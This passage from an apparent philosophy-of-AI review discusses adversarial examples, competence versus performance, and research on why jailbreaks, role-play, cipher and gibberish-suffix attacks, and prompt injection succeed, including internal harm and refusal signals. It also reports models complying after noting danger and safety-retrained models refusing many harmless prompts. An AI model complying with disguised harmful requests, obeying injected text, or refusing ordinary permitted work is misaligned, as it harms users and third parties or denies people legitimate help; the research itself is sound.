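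Their evidence from a full-sized image network is less direct, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition in a network of that kind. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a short list of features. It reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of standard ones, which they took as a sign of less overlap. In the last stage of a standard network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as expected under their account. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, so large increases may occur only with stronger attacks.

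In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave networks lists of numbers as evidence for several classes. The correct class was the one with the largest total, so they could recompute the correct answer after any perturbation. They counted an attack as successful only if the correct answer had stayed the same. They used the angles between the stored classes to predict the best attack. The attacks found by a standard search matched the prediction closely, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks worked.

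The same experiments suggest another reason attacks transfer. When the classes in the data varied independently, networks trained from different starting points stored them at different angles, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain classes tended to appear together in a fixed pattern, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. Attacks may transfer because networks store their features in similar ways, even if the images contain no hidden evidence for the wrong class.

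The results in image classifiers were mixed. Stevinson and colleagues reduced the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network to two dimensions and measured how well the overlap between classes predicted an attack's effect on the classes it was not aimed at. The correlation was 0.89. For example, an attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as the overlaps predicted. With ten dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation dropped to 0.16. It rose again, without reducing the layer, when they increased a common training penalty that keeps a network's weights small, because the penalty led the network to use fewer dimensions. They concluded that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary. In networks that use more dimensions, overlap between the final classes seems to explain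 little, but this measure leaves out overlap between features in earlier layers, which could explain more.

Both accounts could be partly right. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the shifted-label experiment works because perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful for real images, but they did not test this. Ilyas and colleagues have more direct evidence that perturbations carry information about the target class. The overlap account better predicts which perturbation will work, at least in small networks. It also implies a less serious fault in the network, whose features may be good but interfere with each other.

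### Grue emeralds and lens flare

Buckner connects the question of whether a pattern that predicts labels well is a real property of cats to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman's riddle calls something "grue" if it is green before some chosen future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue", yet the two generalisations disagree about what emeralds will look like after the date. The mention of a date in its definition is not enough to rule out "grue", because the same objection can be made to "green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the date, green after it) would say that "green" is the odd word, since it means grue before the date and bleen after it.

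Hidden patterns raise the same problem. The shape of a cat and a faint pattern in its pixels may indicate the same label on nearly every ordinary photograph, and different labels only when an attacker alters the image. Nakkiran had made a related complaint that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. He pointed out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the natural data. The data alone cannot show which of the two a classifier ought to use.

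The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Goodman that evolution has shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Networks have no such history, so they may use features that fit the data equally well but would never occur to a person. Buckner warns against dismissing these features just because people would not think of them. Quine himself expected mature sciences to stop relying on the inborn sense of similarity, and networks already predict how proteins fold better than earlier methods did, perhaps by using patterns that nobody can follow. Similarly, many birds see colours in feathers that are real even though people cannot see them.

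Buckner himself suggests that some hidden patterns may be artefacts, which are neither noise nor properties of the thing in the picture. Lens flare is an example. In a photograph taken towards the sun, the camera and the light together produce bright rings that were not in the sky. The rings are regular, and viewers who know how they arise can use them to work out that the sun was near the edge of the frame, but viewers who don't may mistake them for real objects. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce before they can decide which patterns to trust.

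*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether non-robust features might be an artefact of one way of training networks by comparing several. Much as Ilyas and colleagues had done, the researchers rebuilt images to contain only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on these images in four ways: using labels, matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could read the correct labels from what each network had learned, compared with the same method trained on normal photographs. On CIFAR-10, under the method that suited each least, robust features kept 79% of normal performance and non-robust features kept only 31%. Attacks also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training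 methods, even when the design was the same.

Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Their test was demanding because it scored each kind of feature by its worst result, and a pattern that predicts labels in new photographs is still more than noise. But the result is what one would expect if many of these patterns were artefacts of training with labels. The study also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust images by matching altered copies got only 0.23% of pictures right under a stronger attack, so removing non-robust features from the data is not a dependable defence.

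### From a useful pattern to the concept of a cat

The shifted-label experiment is very hard to reconcile with the idea that networks learn only noise, because noise in the training images would not help a network recognise new photographs. It also changes how much a failure should count against a network's earlier successes. A network that relies on hidden patterns would still make the gibbon error, but it has not just memorised answers, because what it learned carries over to new pictures.

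Goodfellow and colleagues, however, had claimed that classifiers miss the concepts that determine the correct label, not that they learn noise. A pattern can reliably accompany cats without having anything to do with what makes an animal a cat. The experiments therefore help the critics, who must explain how networks can succeed without understanding, because hidden patterns provide an explanation.

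How much they help depends on what the patterns are. The definition counts a pattern as useful if it predicts the labels in a collection of photographs, so the texture of a frog's skin and the green of the pond behind it both qualify if they predict "frog". A network that had picked up fine details of the skin would have learned something about frogs, but one that had picked up the background would have learned where people photograph them, and would do badly with a frog photographed indoors. The 44% score on newly collected photographs shows that the patterns are not specific to one test set, but it does not show which kind they are.

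A network may detect a pattern that really belongs to cats and still lack the concept of a cat. A forensic scientist can identify a cat from a single hair under a microscope, using details that most people have never seen, and nobody doubts that she knows what a cat is. She also knows that sticking the hair to a dog would not turn the dog into a cat. An attacker who adds a cat pattern to a photograph of a dog has done much the same thing, and "cat" is the wrong answer however well the pattern usually predicts cats, because the photograph shows a dog. The experiments show that networks can detect such evidence. They do not test whether a network can distinguish evidence of a cat from a cat, and a classifier that can only choose one of ten labels cannot express the difference.

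## The view that a fooled mind can still understand

A classifier that must choose one of ten labels can answer wrongly because of the labels on offer, regardless of what it has detected in the picture. Some philosophers and psychologists hold more generally that a failure is evidence against a capacity only if no equally good explanation is consistent with having it. For example, a student who knows arithmetic may fail a test because he is nervous, and a tutor who knew this would not conclude that he can't add.

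### Competence and performance

Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, linguists have distinguished competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, whereas one who can't follow a sentence of Mandarin doesn't know the language. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone used both examples to argue that researchers should compare machines with people as carefully as they compare infants or chimpanzees with adults.

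Infants may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating object to fall. Tests that avoid a physical limitation can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract was probably not the main obstacle.

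Firestone suggests three ways to make tests fairer: give machines human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or set each a version of the task that suits it. One of his examples is a picture of a cat with elephant skin, which people call a cat and many image networks label an elephant. After researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the right label, the networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that networks could always have used shape but had no need to. The retraining may instead have given them an ability they lacked, so this example is weaker than the one about infants, who learned nothing from the puppet show.

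Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids assuming that a model has knowledge in the human sense. They then describe three kinds of "auxiliary factor" that can make a competent model fail:

- The test may demand something extra. A researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English, or can simply compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar.
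- The model may have too little computation. Models often fail a problem when they must answer at once and solve it when they can write out intermediate steps.
- Another process may interfere. A network learning clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2, can acquire a general method and still give wrong answers for a while because answers it memorised earlier get in the way.

The conditions of a comparison can matter as much as the model. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

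The distinction would be useless if it could excuse any failure, so Firestone describes one that he thinks it does not excuse. Nine image networks performed at or near chance at judging whether two simple shapes were the same, though ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. Human eyesight gave people no unfair advantage, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and the shapes did not favour people in any evident way. Firestone concluded that these networks really lacked the ability. Three years later, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that certain networks of a newer design could learn the relation and apply it almost perfectly to unfamiliar kinds of image. Firestone's conclusion may still be right about the nine networks it covered.

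### Strawberries, Moses and the surgeon

Language models became known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", a mistake that seems absurd for a system that can write essays. Software cuts the text into fragments called tokens before the model receives it, so the word may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", each as a code number rather than as letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare the mistake to a limit of perception and argue that it supports no strong conclusion about the model's cognitive abilities. The model is roughly in the position of a person who hears the word and has to remember how to spell it. This explanation is easy to test, because it predicts that a model will count better when each letter arrives separately.

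People who hold this view also point to an error that people make too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it seems to happen because people only partly check the words of a question against what they remember. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) gives the example of a question that calls Snoopy, the cartoon dog, a cat. People often miss this error, but they are more likely to notice one when the wrong word is less similar to the right one, such as "mouse" instead of "dog".

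Early language models often fell for such questions. One of the questions in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) asked who designed the Sagrada Família "located in Madrid", when the church is in Barcelona. A version of GPT-3 missed the false assumption in 72% of the questions. People make the same kind of mistake, and nobody concludes from it that they can't understand questions, so the mistake alone doesn't show that a model can't understand them.

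The third case starts from an old riddle in which a father and son are in a car crash and the father dies. The surgeon about to operate on the son says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and language models give it reliably. But they have also given it when someone changed the story so that the mother died in the crash, or so that the surgeon was explicitly a man. One commentator took this as a sign that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation". Grzankowski and colleagues think it resembles the Moses illusion, since in both cases a familiar question triggers a learned answer too quickly.

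The parallel is looser than the one with Moses. A person who says "two" has correctly answered the question the speaker probably meant to ask, whereas a model that names the dead mother as the surgeon has contradicted the story it was just given. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle, and they present these cases only as suggestive evidence.

### The apple labelled "iPod"

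Some image models make mistakes because they can read. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, scores how well an image matches each of a list of written descriptions. When researchers stuck a label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to related words. One unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so writing a few dollar signs across a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a "piggy bank". In a test on 1,000 photographs, adding the word "trash" changed the answer to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, and adding "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" 46.5% of the time.

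Goh and colleagues compared these errors to the Stroop effect. People are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of the word RED if it is printed in blue than if it is printed in red. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), children who can't yet read show little of this interference, and the interference grows as reading becomes automatic. A person who stumbles over the blue RED can see blue, but has difficulty naming it because they can also read.

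CLIP seems to be in a similar position, though it errs far more often. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave it images of colour words in conflicting ink. It identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink colour only about 20% of the time. When they scrambled the letters into nonsense words, about 78% of its answers matched the ink. Anyone appealing to competence needs a control like this, which shows that the model can usually identify the colour once the competing word is gone.

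The difference in size still needs explaining. Goh and colleagues point out that CLIP, unlike people, cannot slow down when the task gets harder, which would count as a limit on computation. But models that write out their answers are also vulnerable. Teker and colleagues found that one such model, Qwen2-VL, named the ink colour correctly between 24% and 97% of the time, depending on how they worded the question. The top score suggests that the model can see the colour, and the range suggests that it does not reliably grasp which feature the question is about. Later models have a similar problem when asked to identify fonts. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), most models' accuracy fell to 6.7%, the rate for guessing, when the text spelled out the name of a different font.

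### Looking like a bagel and being one

Other adversarial images are abstract patterns that an algorithm has evolved until a network confidently labels them "bagel" or "pinwheel". Their creators described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this claim. They showed people 48 such patterns, each with two labels, and asked which label a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another experiment, people said what each image was, choosing from all 48 labels, and 90% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

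Zhou and Firestone explain the result with a distinction between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to choose the best label from its list, so its output can't show this difference. People given the same list make similar choices. On this reading, "bagel" means only that the image looks more like a bagel than like anything else on the list.

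The 90% figure overstates the agreement. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that a person who matched the network on just two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. By that measure, about 45% of people guessing without seeing the images would also count. The average person matched the network on about 10% of the images, where guessing would give 2%. They then ran a test in which all the labels offered suited the image. For a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People chose the network's label only 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although the network had been over 99% confident with 1,000 labels available. With a new set of images resembling television static, people did no better than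 chance.

People can see some of the resemblances that networks use, but usually not enough to single out the network's answer. The limited list of labels can't explain why the network called a panda a gibbon, because "panda" was on the list and the network had chosen it before the image was altered. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered image. They suggest that the limits of human eyesight may be the reason, which experiments on human perception can test.

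Buckner's reading of the same study is less favorable to networks. He takes it to suggest that networks judge similarity much as people do but lack the means to distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. If he is right, the network is missing part of what it takes to have the concept of a bagel, whereas if the problem is only the list of labels, a network with a richer list might do better without learning anything new about bagels.

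### How finely to define the capacity

Whether a factor is auxiliary depends on what the capacity includes. Grzankowski and colleagues call deciding this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a machine without it has no beliefs. If a belief requires only simple assertions or choices that depend on the circumstances, a chess computer has beliefs. Knowing how belief works in people is not enough to determine which of its features are essential.

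A dispute about analogies shows the problem in practice. Language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave models an alphabet in a shuffled order, and performance dropped, which they took as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had run the original tests, replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a programming tool. People have to count too, but they find it easier. The models may be able to reason by analogy if that ability is separate from counting, but they had only part of it if it includes whatever is needed to carry a pattern into an unfamiliar alphabet.

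Millière and Rathkopf's partial solution is to ask how general a system's method is, regardless of whether people use the same one. By this test, a network with its own procedure for adding any two numbers can add, but one that looks up memorised sums cannot. This rules out objections based only on a method's strangeness, but it leaves open which cases the method must cover, which is obvious for addition but not for recognising pandas.

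### What shared mistakes leave open

A sceptic can accept that the human examples show people can understand something and still get it wrong. But the examples don't show that a model's errors have the same cause as the human errors they resemble. If they did, both should respond to the same conditions, and some of the model's errors don't obviously respond as a person's would. When Teker and colleagues told Qwen2-VL to ignore the written word and name only the ink colour, it was right 31.1% of the time. A shorter question that did not mention the word raised this to 60.0%. They suggest that the longer instruction drew attention to the word, but we would expect that instruction to help a person who understood it.

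The comparison can also suggest that people lack some understanding. Many people judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them alone, which is impossible. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Grzankowski and colleagues note that psychologists do not take it to show that people are incapable of reasoning about such probabilities. It may still show a local gap in their understanding of probability. If so, a model with the same bias would have the same gap, even though people share it.

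*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether researchers are entitled to discount errors made by people but count those made by models. Buckner calls one form of this double standard "anthropofabulation", which his *Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes as scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. Fairness requires the same standard for both, but that standard could be strict enough that people's errors also reveal limits to their understanding.

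Even on the lenient standard, some failures are easier to excuse than others. Millière and Rathkopf's test for an extra demand is whether the failure comes from parts of the system that do not contribute to its normal successes. The miscounted r's nearly pass, since the model never received the letters it had to count. The panda is harder to excuse. If the same hidden patterns lead a network to the right label on ordinary photographs and to the wrong one under attack, the failure comes from what normally makes the network succeed.

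## The view that jailbreaks show weak rule-keeping rather than weak comprehension

On this view, a successful jailbreak counts against a model's rule-keeping, not its comprehension. The library assistant that named the murderer during a game of make-believe answered correctly, which required working out which novel the reader meant and what the reader wanted to know. The network that called a panda a gibbon, by contrast, misidentified the picture. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, drew this distinction early on, writing that jailbreaks "aim to elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors".

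To give a useful answer to a disguised request, a model has to find the request inside the disguise. If the disguise had merely confused the model, a relevant and correct answer would be very unlikely. It is more likely that the model understood the request and that its refusal training did not extend to this case. If a disguise works by confusing the model, it should also make the model's answers worse, which we should not expect if it only gets around the model's rules.

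### Answers that stay good under attack

Researchers call the loss of quality under attack the "jailbreak tax". Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it in five models made by their employer, Anthropic, from the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. They applied 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five tests of biological knowledge and reasoning. The questions were harmless and had known answers, so the researchers could compare each model's scores with and without a jailbreak:

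relative loss = (normal score − score under attack) / normal score.

For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, with the maximum allowance for reasoning, lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

Across all the models, performance fell by 21.8% on the test that depended most on reasoning, compared with 12.0% on the one that depended on it least. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a complicated disguise uses up capacity that the model needs to answer the question, though they did not test this. In a preliminary trial on a longer task with many steps, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 fell by an average of 40%, so the evidence that ability survives an attack is strongest for single questions.

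The weaker models' losses show that a model that cannot follow a disguised request tends to give a useless answer, so the attacker needs the model to understand the request. Nineteen of the jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. In a sample of transcripts, success at decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with success at answering.

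The study used harmless questions, so a high score shows that a model can find the question inside the disguise, but not that it would notice a dangerous question. The study also covers only one company's models, and most of the jailbreaks do not get past the filters that Anthropic now runs alongside those models.

### Why refusal covers less ground than ability

In 2023, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why a chat model might comply with a harmful request that it understands, both stemming from how developers train it. The first is "competing objectives". A model learns to predict text, then to follow instructions, and also to refuse certain requests. These goals can conflict, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would go against the other two goals. In the library example, playing the reader's game conflicts with keeping the ending secret.

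They call the other cause "mismatched generalization". A model learns its general abilities from much more varied text than its safety training uses, so it can follow some requests in forms that the safety training never covered. Suppose a museum tells a new guard to stop visitors from carrying umbrellas into the galleries. The guard may let in a visitor with a ski pole, even though he can see what it is, because the rule he learned was about umbrellas.

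Wei and colleagues designed attacks around the two causes and tried them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the companies' own safety tests. They concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise attackers can use abilities the mechanisms lack. Both models are long out of date, but the two causes remain the usual starting point for explaining jailbreaks, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports newer evidence for the second.

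### Recognising harm and refusing it

Wei and colleagues inferred these causes from models' behavior. Other researchers have since looked inside models for a more direct sign that a jailbroken model represents the request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared chat models' internal states at the end of the user's request with those at the end of the whole prompt, which includes a few fixed markers between the request and the answer.

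Models sometimes accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, so the researchers could separate harm from refusal. When a model was going to accept a harmful request, its state at the end of the request resembled its state for harmful requests that it refused. By the end of the prompt, its state resembled that for harmless requests that it accepted. The state reflected whether the request was harmful before it reflected whether the model would accept it.

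The researchers then subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gave a "harmfulness direction" in the model's internal space. They found a "refusal direction" in a similar way at the later point. In Llama 2, an open model from Meta, Zhao and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

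Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the model's state can make it refuse to explain how to bake a cake. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether the cake request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the request was dangerous, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to produce words of refusal, such as "No", rather than a judgement that the request is dangerous.

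Jailbreaks generally weakened the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong under some of them. Even retraining a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal. In one model, Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to detect 75% of the jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model designed to catch unsafe prompts, detected 17.8%.

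A sceptic might say that the harmfulness direction only tracks subject matter, since dangerous requests tend to be about different things from requests for cake. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, reduced this problem by writing a harmless twin for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammar and type of answer. Let r be the average difference between a model's internal states for the harmful requests and for their twins. Let d be the same difference when both appear inside a role-play. The share of the original signal that survives is then

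(d · r) / (r · r),

which is near 1 if the signal keeps its full strength and near 0 if it disappears. When a role-play succeeded, the signal stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins. The researchers then reversed selected parts of this internal change while leaving the prompt alone, and refusals returned. This is good evidence that the role-play worked by weakening the effect of the harm signal on the answer, and not by hiding the harm from the model.

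Other jailbreaks hide the harm signal. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that many jailbreaks weaken it, though how much a jailbreak weakened the signal did not match how often it worked. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of attack on two small open models and found a different pattern for each.

| Kind of attack | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
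|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Strong | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| Disguising the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Chua and colleagues interpret the last column as showing that a model recognises harmful content while writing it, too late to change course. But by then the model is also reading the harmful text, so the signal may be a response to the answer rather than a delayed recognition of what the user wanted. The researchers also trained the models to make the harm and refusal signals rise together, and average attack success fell to less than a quarter of its previous level. This suggests that a missing connection between the two signals was a large part of the problem, although the training also included ordinary practice in refusing.

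Models that write out their reasoning before answering can fail in a similar way. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal state. In poorly defended models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. They concluded that these models had identified the harm and then suppressed the refusal. However, the classifier cannot fully separate recognition of harm from a tendency to refuse, because it was trained on harmful requests as examples of refusal and ordinary conversation as examples of compliance.

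### When a model misses the harm

Working out what someone wants is different from noticing that it is harmful. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on texts that either stated or implied a harmful aim. On average, the models avoided fulfilling at least 95% of the aims when they were stated, but only 40% to 60% when they were implied. The models still seemed to catch the implication. When the researchers checked one of them, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, it worked out at least 95% of harmless aims implied in the same way.

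Fu and colleagues then examined this model's written reasoning. When it reasoned briefly, 72.7% of its responses pieced together the harmful aim without identifying it as harmful, and another 20.3% noted the danger but complied anyway. When it reasoned at length, these figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%, and 76% of its responses were safe. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what happens inside a model, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that jailbroken models always recognise harm and merely fail to act on it.

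### Attacks with nothing to misunderstand

Some attacks add strings of characters that mean nothing to people. The strings contain no story or false excuse, so it is hard to say what the model could have misunderstood. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), such strings interfere with the refusal signal as it passes through the model. They also do little damage to the model's other abilities. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, an established attack of this kind barely lowered any model's scores, and a newer one lowered the best model's scores by 2%.

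These strings fit the rule-keeping view better than the idea that jailbreaks work by deceiving the model, but they also resemble the pixel patterns that fool image classifiers. In both cases, a computer searches for input that strongly affects the model but means nothing to a person. A person who kept rules badly might give in to a good excuse, but not to gibberish. "Weak rule-keeping" therefore describes the result of these attacks without explaining why the model breaks its rules.

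### Who is speaking

In a prompt injection, the instruction may be harmless and the model may understand every word of it. The assistant that added a pancake recipe to its summary of the emails understood what the words meant. A rule against harmful requests would not have helped, because the only problem with the request was its source.

A language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text. Developers insert labels to show which parts come from the user and which from a web page or an email, but these labels are just more text in the same stream. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds.

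To show this, the researchers put the same passages of web text under different labels and trained a classifier to tell from a model's internal state which label a passage had. They then applied it to an ordinary conversation about gardening. When the labels were correct, the classifier gave passages from one source an average probability of 85% of belonging to that source. The figure was 83% when the researchers removed the labels and 85% when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's. They also made 1,000 attempts to get a model to leak private data, which succeeded 2% of the time when the model's internal confusion about the source was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

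The rule-keeping view fits prompt injection less well than it fits jailbreaks. A clerk who mistook an advertisement for an order from her manager would have misunderstood the situation, even if she understood the advertisement. How much a similar mistake counts against a model depends on whether its design gave it an adequate way to distinguish instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that ordinary models encode the two in the same way, and proposes a design that encodes them differently. Models with this design separated instructions from data better even without special safety training, which suggests that at least part of the confusion comes from the form of the input.

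### Knowing a rule and knowing what it is for

The philosopher Raphaël Millière thinks that the failure to refuse has a deeper cause than a gap in training. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025), he notes that developers usually try to instil norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. These norms can conflict, for example when an honest and helpful answer would be dangerous. Many of the most effective jailbreaks create or exploit such a conflict.

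People often face such conflicts. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the example of someone who can keep a promise or prevent a serious accident, but not both. The promise creates a real obligation, but a person who thinks about it will see that preventing the accident matters more. Millière argues that the usual safety training gives models separate tendencies to help and to refuse, without the ability to weigh one norm against another, and that the wording of a prompt determines which tendency the model follows.

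According to Millière, a system that really deliberated about norms would reliably detect conflicts between them, even in unfamiliar situations, and judge how much each norm matters in the case at hand. It would then resolve the conflict on principle and act on the result. In his examples, DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing, sometimes wrote down a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer. In other cases it refused in its final answer, but its reasoning already contained the dangerous information.

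Millière agrees with the rule-keeping view that the model has usually understood the request. He does not attribute jailbreaks to a lack of knowledge about the world, because models can readily identify a far-fetched story as unusual when asked directly, and some attacks use plausible stories. But his argument leads to a different objection, that a system unable to weigh a norm against others has not grasped what the norm is for. A museum guard who stops umbrellas and admits ski poles knows the rule but has missed its purpose, which is to keep long, pointed objects away from the paintings. A guard who understood the purpose would stop the ski poles and let a child keep the paper umbrella from her drink.

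Models sometimes comply with harmful requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model that other researchers had retrained for safety. Both complied less with harmful requests than the original did, but they refused 41.2% and 36.4% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original. They seem to apply a rule without regard to its purpose. However, Zhao and colleagues found that when models refused harmless requests, their internal states at the end of the request still resembled those for other harmless requests. Those models seem to have recognised that the request was safe and refused it anyway. Excessive refusal may therefore have the same cause as jailbreaks, a poor connection between recognising harm and acting on it.

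Millière's evidence from R1 consists of a few detailed examples from early 2025, and he regards newer training methods as promising. One, from OpenAI, trains models to consult written safety policies while they reason. It reduced both harmful answers and mistaken refusals in the o1 model, although attackers could still jailbreak o1. Fu and colleagues saw improvement with longer reasoning, which also fits Millière's account, since more deliberation should help if a lack of deliberation is the problem.

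The two sides can agree on nearly all of these findings because they mean different things by "understanding". Defenders of the rule-keeping view mean working out what someone is asking, and there is strong evidence that jailbroken models can do this. The objection based on Millière's argument is about grasping why a rule exists. A harmfulness signal is relevant to that, but a model could sort harmful requests from harmless ones very accurately without grasping why the difference matters.

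Breaking a rule does not prove that someone fails to understand its purpose. A guard who knows why the museum bans umbrellas may still let a friend bring one in, and we would call him unreliable rather than say he didn't understand the ban. The role-play attacks that Chowdhury and colleagues studied resemble this case, since the harm signal was present but had too little effect on the answer. The model that pieced together a harmful aim without identifying it as harmful is more like a guard who has learned only that umbrellas are banned. Millière would count both as failures of deliberation, because he requires a system to act on the conclusion it reaches. Whether both are also failures of understanding depends on whether someone can fully understand a norm that does not affect what they do, a question philosophers also ask about people.

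## Whether understanding requires getting altered cases right

A guard who understands why a museum bans umbrellas can handle cases that the ban does not mention, such as a ski pole or a child's paper umbrella. Several philosophers treat this ability as central to understanding in general. They had scientists and students in mind, though, so their accounts do not settle whether understanding also requires handling cases that an opponent has chosen to cause a mistake.

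### What-if questions

The philosopher James Woodward argued that explanations let people answer questions about what would have happened under different conditions, such as how long a kettle would have taken to boil if it had been half full. Building on his idea, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski define understanding something as being able to make correct what-if inferences about it, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*. Feeling sure is not enough, because people often think they know how a helicopter gets off the ground or how pedals move a bicycle and turn out to be badly wrong.

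On this definition, understanding comes in degrees. People understand more when they can make more correct inferences and more precise ones. Ylikoski's *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* adds that these inferences should answer diverse questions. Some inferences matter more than others, in theory or in practice, so some wrong answers reduce understanding more than others.

Alison Hills describes the ability needed for understanding differently, as "cognitive control". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) presents her example of the claim that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy. People could accept this on trust and hardly see how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand it, they must be able to use that connection, for example by drawing the right conclusion in similar cases.

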